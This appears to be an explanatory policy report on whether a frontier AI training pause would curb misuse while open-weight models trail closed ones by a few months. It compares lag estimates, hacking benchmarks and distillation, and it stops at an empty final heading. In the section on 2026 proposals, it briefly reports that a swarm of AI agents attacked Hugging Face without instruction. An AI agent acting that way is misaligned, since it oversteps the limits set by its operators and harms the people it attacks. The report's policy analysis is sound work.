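# Does Pausing Frontier AI Reduce Misuse When Open-Weight Models Follow Months Behind?

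## What would a frontier pause stop, and how is it meant to reduce misuse?

A frontier pause is a halt to training AI models more capable than today's best. Some people support one partly because they worry that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments will misuse powerful AI to break into computer systems on a large scale or to make biological weapons. How much of this misuse a pause would prevent depends on how companies build and distribute their models, especially those that anyone can download.

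An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, computers make many small adjustments to the weights using huge quantities of text and other data. The finished weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes (counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations). Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so a person with a copy of the weights can use the model without having to train it.

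OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights on servers they control, which makes these models closed. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) prefers that term to "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it for a new purpose. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models of mid-2025 were about 400 times the size of others. Only the most capable open-weight models are relevant here.

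The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and in 2026 closed models hold it. Their developers use safeguards to stop the models from helping with harm, such as training them to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do, and closing accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Anthropic could block them because their requests passed through its service. When someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, the developer cannot see what they do, and they can remove the trained refusals with a little further training.

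The danger threshold is the capability level at which a person attempting large-scale harm gets serious help from a model. There are several such thresholds, because a model may be very capable at hacking but provide poor guidance on virology, and a trained microbiologist needs different help from a beginner.

### Four measures that go by the name of a pause

People use "pause" for at least four different measures, and an open-weight developer would feel them very differently.

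| Measure | What stops | Whom it binds | Would an open-weight developer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Training of models beyond the present frontier | Companies at the frontier, and others once they reach it | Not directly, until it catches up |
| Deployment pause | Customers' access to new models; training may go on | Companies that sell access to closed models | Only by losing newer models to copy from |
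| Compute cap | Training runs above a fixed number of operations | Anyone with enough chips to exceed the cap | Only if its own runs come near the cap |
| Release pause | Publication of weights | Open-weight developers | At once |

The best-known call for a training pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. The institute wanted a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and that models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones (Amodei, 2026).

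A training pause has a different weakness against misuse, because it limits capabilities to the present frontier but lets every developer below that level keep advancing towards it. If the danger threshold lies above the present frontier, a pause that bound every developer in the world would keep every model short of it. But if the best closed models have already crossed the threshold, even a worldwide training pause would let open-weight developers cross it too without breaking any rule.

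*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when they found them, rather than at a set time. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought laboratories should pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Pausing in response to test results addresses the concern about misuse better, but it works only on developers who run the tests and act on the results.

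On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI also paused some of its training during 2026. Anthropic's pause bound only Anthropic, but it could still affect open-weight developers in one way, by limiting distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If outsiders cannot use the stronger model, they have no outputs to train on. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

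A thief could still copy an unreleased model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal.

A compute cap is attractive because operations can be counted, whereas capability is a matter of judgement. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September 2026, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all, which would make a training pause hard to define, let alone enforce. But counting operations can also be difficult. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. A cap also restricts only large training runs, so a developer who gets good results from small ones can carry on as before.

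Only a release pause directly limits which models people can download. Developers could still train models under it, keep the weights private and sell access. But a release pause is a rule about publication, with its own politics and enforcement problems, and people seldom mean it when they talk about pausing AI. Below, "frontier pause" means a training pause, and its effect on misuse depends heavily on whether it binds only the leading companies or open-weight developers as well.

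### The argument from misuse, step by step

None of the 2026 proposals described below spells out the misuse case for a pause in full, but its steps are simple enough:

1. Large-scale misuse needs a capable model.
2. Capable models appear first at a few companies.
3. If those companies stop, the capability arrives later for everyone, attackers included.

The first step assumes that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of expertise. A strong model could stand in for the specialist they cannot recruit, while a weak one adds little to what they can find with a search engine. The evidence for this is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had shown that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity, and that he believed biological risks might soon follow. However, a pause on future models would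 not prevent harm that people can already do with existing ones.

There is little dispute about the second step. The largest training runs need more chips than most developers can get, so new capabilities tend to appear first at a handful of firms. But Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If one company paused alone, a rival would soon train the model it had declined to train, so the argument holds only if all the leaders stop together.

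The third step matters most. Pausing the leading developers delays the capability for everyone only if the developers behind them depend on their work. They do to some extent, since they distil the leaders' models, read their papers, and learn from their products what is possible. If open-weight developers make most of their progress this way, a pause slows them too. But if they have their own researchers, chips and methods, they will reach the capability at roughly the same time as they would have anyway, and the pause will only have stopped closed models from reaching it first.

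How much a pause reduces misuse depends partly on how well the safeguards of closed models work. A closed model beyond the danger threshold is dangerous in an attacker's hands only if its safeguards fail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) treats misuse as depending on which safeguards the developer has put in place and how it tests them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of Anthropic's strategy, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. If the safeguards hold, the attacker's best tool is an open-weight model, and a pause by the leading companies helps only to the extent that it slows open-weight models, which those companies do not make. If the safeguards often fail, the pause helps more directly, by preventing a dangerous closed model from being built.

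The usual argument for a delay is that it would give defenders time for work such as repairing software and screening orders for dangerous biological materials. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a podcast interview in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels."

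Three facts put the argument in doubt. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by months. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. And algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data, lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so more developers can afford to reach it each year.

### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

Two texts shaped the debate in 2026, and misuse is the main reason in neither.

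The earlier one is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement is only a few sentences long. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) reprints it in full and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

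The signatories say companies may be close to automating AI research, in which case capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace. They want the means to slow development if necessary, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observes, they are not calling for a stop or a pause. The text doesn't mention misuse or open weights, though its phrase "emerging risks" could be read to include misuse.

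Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which followed in September, lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but it gives two other reasons for his change of mind about slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he believes has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, although nobody had told them to. Both reasons concern AI that its makers fail to control. News coverage sometimes blurred the difference between loss of control and misuse. For example, the full headline of Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* includes the word "misuse", though the story correctly gives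 the other two reasons as the primary ones.

Amodei is also explicit that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

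Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models, are included only in the last and hardest step. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China within that step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the lowest to a full pause at the highest. Only the lowest level is plainly about misuse, and it would not require anyone to stop training models.

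Amodei had stated his position on open weights in July, when some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Writing for Anthropic, he accepts that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them after release. He still opposes a ban, because he thinks the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks instead for controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He argues that chip controls would reduce misuse indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. If he is right, chip controls and safety testing would do much more to address the risks of open-weight models than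 pacing American companies would.

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but his proposals are somewhat closer to a pause in practice than his earlier position was. He wants legislation that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mathur reports that this framework would let regulators block a model's commercial release, and even its training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. A US regulator with these powers could stop an American developer of either kind of model, but not a Chinese one. Mowshowitz, writing on 2 December, notes that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls alongside the proposal.

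Misuse seems to have played a part in Anthropic's own hold on new releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog article and not a strong source, says the hold will last until the company is better at flagging misuse. Scripps News describes the purpose more broadly, as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development. On either account, the hold covers only Anthropic's models, so an attacker who uses a downloaded model can ignore it.

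## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

In 2026, the best open-weight models were between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because researchers tested different skills and compared different dates. The estimated lag tends to be longer for hacking than for general ability, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for biology.

### How researchers turn scores into months

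Researchers usually take an open-weight model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), or on an index that combines several benchmarks, and find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Raschka used because it puts models from different years on a common scale. The earliest closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

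By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and the closed model it matched was 29 days older. The lag drops when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by one day each day until the next one. Estimates that use only release days therefore measure the lag at its shortest.

The measured lag also depends on whether the researcher starts from the closed model or the open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Among the models Epoch AI lists, the first open-weight one to pass GPT-5 is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 and came out in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5. But the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which gives a lag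 of five months. The second lag is shorter because Kimi K2.6 scored far enough above GPT-5 to match a newer model. The eight-month figure is more useful to defenders who want to know how long they have after a closed model appears, but nearly all published estimates start from the open-weight model.

The gap in points can change while the lag in months barely moves. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model on Epoch's list, was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but the lag had grown by only three days. If neither closed nor open-weight models improve, the gap in points stays the same while the lag keeps growing. The lag is the better measure of how much warning defenders get, while the gap in points better reflects how much weaker an attacker's model is than the best one.

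### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points, using models that go back to 2023. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026. They compare the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Converting points into time at OpenAI's pace would therefore give a lag twice as long as Epoch's estimate.

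Matching Epoch's scores by hand also gives a somewhat longer lag than its four-month average. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was nearly six months behind GPT-5, the earliest closed model on the list to reach its score, and Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. This is only weak evidence against the four-month figure because the scores are uncertain. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148 to 159. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarised the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the average gap.

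yaroslavvb and Raschka both calculated how far open-weight models lag from Artificial Analysis's scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) identifies 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Raschka's figures for major releases range from about two to six months, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, and 175 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026.

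The US government estimates a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

CAISI got this result with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

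p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task when its capability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ). CAISI estimated θ and δ from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and plotted θ on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher succeeds about 91% of the time. This method can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. But it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which works badly for a model that is strong in some skills and weak in others.

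All these estimates concern large models that need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters (weights), far too many for a home computer. People with only a consumer graphics chip are further behind. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for such chips match the frontier within a year.

### Estimates for hacking

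The most detailed public measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

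AISI used two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with over ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a limit on how much text it could process. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

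The other kind was a set of cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI describes one in detail, "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when new.

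AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders, so the results don't show that any model could break into a well-guarded network. Still, large-scale misuse is more like a range than a short task, and an attacker without expertise needs a model that can keep going without help. For such an attacker, the longer lag estimate is probably more accurate.

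CAISI's cyber tests agree with AISI's short tasks, since they also match GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Between them, the estimates for this one model cover most of the range for 2026:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | AISI |
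| Combined cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | CAISI |
| Combined general benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 | AISI |

In the newest estimate of cyber skills, the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. It scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. The estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and Jaeho Lee, dated 16 October, and uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber skills.

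### How one benchmark can make the lag disappear

On CyberGym alone, the open-weight GLM-5.3 seems not to lag behind the frontier by the usual matching method. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks in which a model has to find flaws in source code and confirm them. On the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports a score of 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's model and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

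ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. According to CAISI, it uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run any code the model supplies. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's model and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 also trailed on a third test, ExploitGym, completing 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 247 for Anthropic's model and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

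Sources differ on which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* call it Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* names Fable 5, and Z.ai's download page labels the same scores "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The label may mean that another model handled some tasks, in which case the scores might understate the best that Anthropic's models can do.

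The difference is hard to see on CyberGym, partly because all the models do well on it. The eight in Z.ai's table score between 77.2% and 84.5%, and GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Anthropic's model is small enough to be chance. Training may also have raised GLM-5.3's score, since Axios reports that Z.ai had it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Finding a flaw is useful to an attacker, but someone still has to turn it into an attack, and a beginner would need the model for that too.

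The gap on ExploitBench is large in points, but it may not mean a very long lag. CAISI measured Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 57.2%, and GLM-5.3 came close to that about four months later. CAISI and Z.ai ran the test differently, and Z.ai gave credit for a stage if the model reached it in any of three versions of a task, which tends to raise the score. But their results for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart (21.4% and 24.4%). On this benchmark, GLM-5.3 is much weaker than the best closed models of summer 2026 but only a little weaker than the best of that spring. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is a better guide to the overall lag because it doesn't rest on a single test.

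### What could make the estimates wrong

Companies can have closed models for months before releasing them. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, and Tech Jack Solutions attributes the same point to Epoch. If so, the lag behind the true frontier is longer than any of these figures. The extra lag matters less for misuse, since an attacker would have to steal a private model, but it complicates measuring the effect of a pause. If companies keep training without releasing new models, open-weight models will appear to catch up even if the private gap is as large as before.

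Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, on purpose or by training on text that contains the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, but by 36 on PortBench. The two benchmarks test different skills, so tuning may not explain all of the difference, but the difference is a good reason to distrust estimates of a short lag based on public tests. Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, calls the benchmark scores "a de facto ceiling" on how good the model is. He accepts a lag of four to seven months only if one counts from public release, leaves out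 Anthropic's Mythos models and ignores weaknesses that benchmarks miss.

Testers can also underrate models by leaving out the carefully chosen instructions and software tools that often improve their performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without an instruction that Z.ai supplies. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

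AISI also gave every model the same amount of text to work with, although open-weight models are much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts wouldn't help a model that always stalls at the same step, but on tasks that open-weight models sometimes complete, the practical lag could be shorter than the measured one.

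The choice of dates can shift the measured lag by months. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, so the lag for a model that matched o3 varies by almost four months depending on which date is used. Open-weight models also have two dates, the announcement and the release of the weights. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the announcement, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. For misuse, the release date of the weights is the right one, and Raschka uses it. The best starting point for working out how a halt to training affects the developers behind would be the day training finished, which none of these dates gives.

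Benchmark tuning and private models both make the measured lag too short, while weak testing makes it too long. The sizes of these errors differ from model to model, so they don't necessarily cancel out. PortBench suggests that tuning can have a large effect, while AISI describes its own underestimate as slight. The true lag in ability is therefore probably longer than the published figures.

### Is there a figure for biology?

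AISI, CAISI and Epoch have all estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, but none of these estimates covers the skills someone would need to make a biological weapon. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

The nearest evidence is CAISI's testing of GLM-5.2 on science questions. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, Mythos Preview 92.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. On FrontierScience, a set of short-answer problems at the level of international science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, and the other three scored between 79% and 83%. The lag in general scientific knowledge therefore looks short. However, a person can answer such questions well and still be unable to grow a virus, and the benchmarks mix biology with other sciences.

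CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions to measure how often it would answer and in how much detail. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so this test does not show how far the model's ability lags behind the frontier.

The lag could be longer in biology than in hacking. Companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software, so Z.ai had a commercial motive to train GLM-5.3 on security work, but there is no comparable market for help with dangerous pathogens. On the other hand, if much of the useful help is textbook knowledge, the GPQA scores suggest that open-weight models already have most of it. Until someone gives the same biological tests to open and closed models, with refusals switched off, applying the three to seven month lag from other fields to biology is a guess.

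### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The estimates that cover more than one period differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for cyber fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In yaroslavvb's figures, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to as little as 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

The long-run decline Yaroslavvb found is doubtful. He used the 2026 version of the Intelligence Index for every model. Its tests are so hard for older models that, as he notes, the order among the weakest is noisy. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that using one set of benchmarks for the whole history is a mistake, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. DeepSeek V3 shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. In the scores Epoch published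 in 2025, the first closed models to match it came out in September 2024, only three and a half months earlier.

The decline in the lag that AISI measured is more convincing, because the same institute did the testing in both periods. But GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since its tests began. The institute says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, compared with AISI's four to seven for GLM-5.2. The lag might have grown again after April, or the estimates might differ only because Epoch's index contains different tests.

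The results for general ability in late 2026 are just as mixed. In August, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, close behind Claude Opus 5 at 63. By December, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The 3-point and 18-point gaps aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, and Tom's Hardware says some of the new ones count against Chinese models. On Raschka's common scale, Moonshot has come closer to the frontier with each release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

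Tom's Hardware also reports that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because they have less access to advanced chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Its article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* had reported Mozilla's estimate of about four months. The nine-month figure is a projection based on recent restrictions, and no leading open-weight model has yet been that far behind on any of the 2026 measurements above. On Raschka's scale, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 in early December, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The time open-weight developers take to reach that score will be the first real test of whether the restrictions have slowed them.

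## Would open-weight models keep improving if the leading companies stopped?

Open-weight models would almost certainly keep improving if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped training better models. Open-weight developers could still study and copy the leaders' existing models, so they would probably continue at close to their present speed until they caught up. After that, they would have nobody to follow and would probably slow down, though no one has measured by how much.

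Open-weight developers have much less computing power than the leading companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. The essay describes how a company with a tenth of the compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A pause would affect each of these approaches differently.

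### Inventing methods

Followers would continue their own research during a pause, and Chinese developers have a good research record. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. It also devised GRPO, which reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and its developer rewards the successful attempts.

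Moonshot built two of its own published ideas into Kimi K3. One cuts the memory and computation needed for long inputs, and the other lets each layer of the model draw selectively on earlier layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that these two ideas, together with a sparser design and better training methods and data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K3's predecessor. Some of the improvements in training and data may have come from outside Moonshot.

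Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent faster than leaders. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with few chips can test fewer ideas. Leaders can also pay more: early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. But a shortage of chips encourages developers to try risky ideas that save compute, while a leader with a much larger training run loses more if such an idea fails.

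Followers wouldn't need to be more inventive than the leaders to keep improving their models during a pause, but their research would probably become more expensive. In *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Brand discussed why Chinese developers seem to spend so much less on each model. Lambert recalled a Moonshot engineer telling him it helps that the company is only trying to catch up. Once Moonshot passed the stalled leaders, it would have to pay for the kind of failed experiments that the leaders pay for now.

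### Copying methods

Followers can hire researchers away from the leaders, and they can sometimes copy a method from very little information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months.

Something similar happened after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train one of them, DeepSeek-R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1.

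Followers would keep copying the leaders' methods for some time after the leaders stopped, because they always have some left to reproduce. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months for a training run. Work that the leaders finished just before a pause could therefore still be improving open-weight models half a year later. How soon new ideas stopped appearing would depend on the terms of the pause, since a halt to large training runs would not necessarily stop the leaders from doing small experiments and publishing the results.

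However, copying has never fully replaced research. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy finished methods. Leading companies also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their weights. Epoch AI thinks copying falls well short of making up for a tenfold gap in compute.

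### Training on the leaders' outputs

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. In the original technique, the smaller model learned to match the probabilities the larger one gave to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that developers today usually buy a stronger model's answers and train on the text, which is closer to producing artificial training data.

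The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, totaling roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and one science test, GPQA. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

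| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student model kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH, but it lost more than half on GPQA. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A developer who cares about one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one who wants a model that is good at everything.

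Estimates of how much compute distillation saves across many skills are rougher. The research model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from its larger ones and probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it.

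A training pause would do little to stop distillation at first. If a leading company stopped training but kept selling access to its best model, followers could keep training their own models on its outputs and approach its level. Distillation would stop helping them only when they reached that level, because the leader would have no stronger model to learn from. To stop distillation sooner, the leading companies would have to restrict access to models they already sell.

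### What Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of

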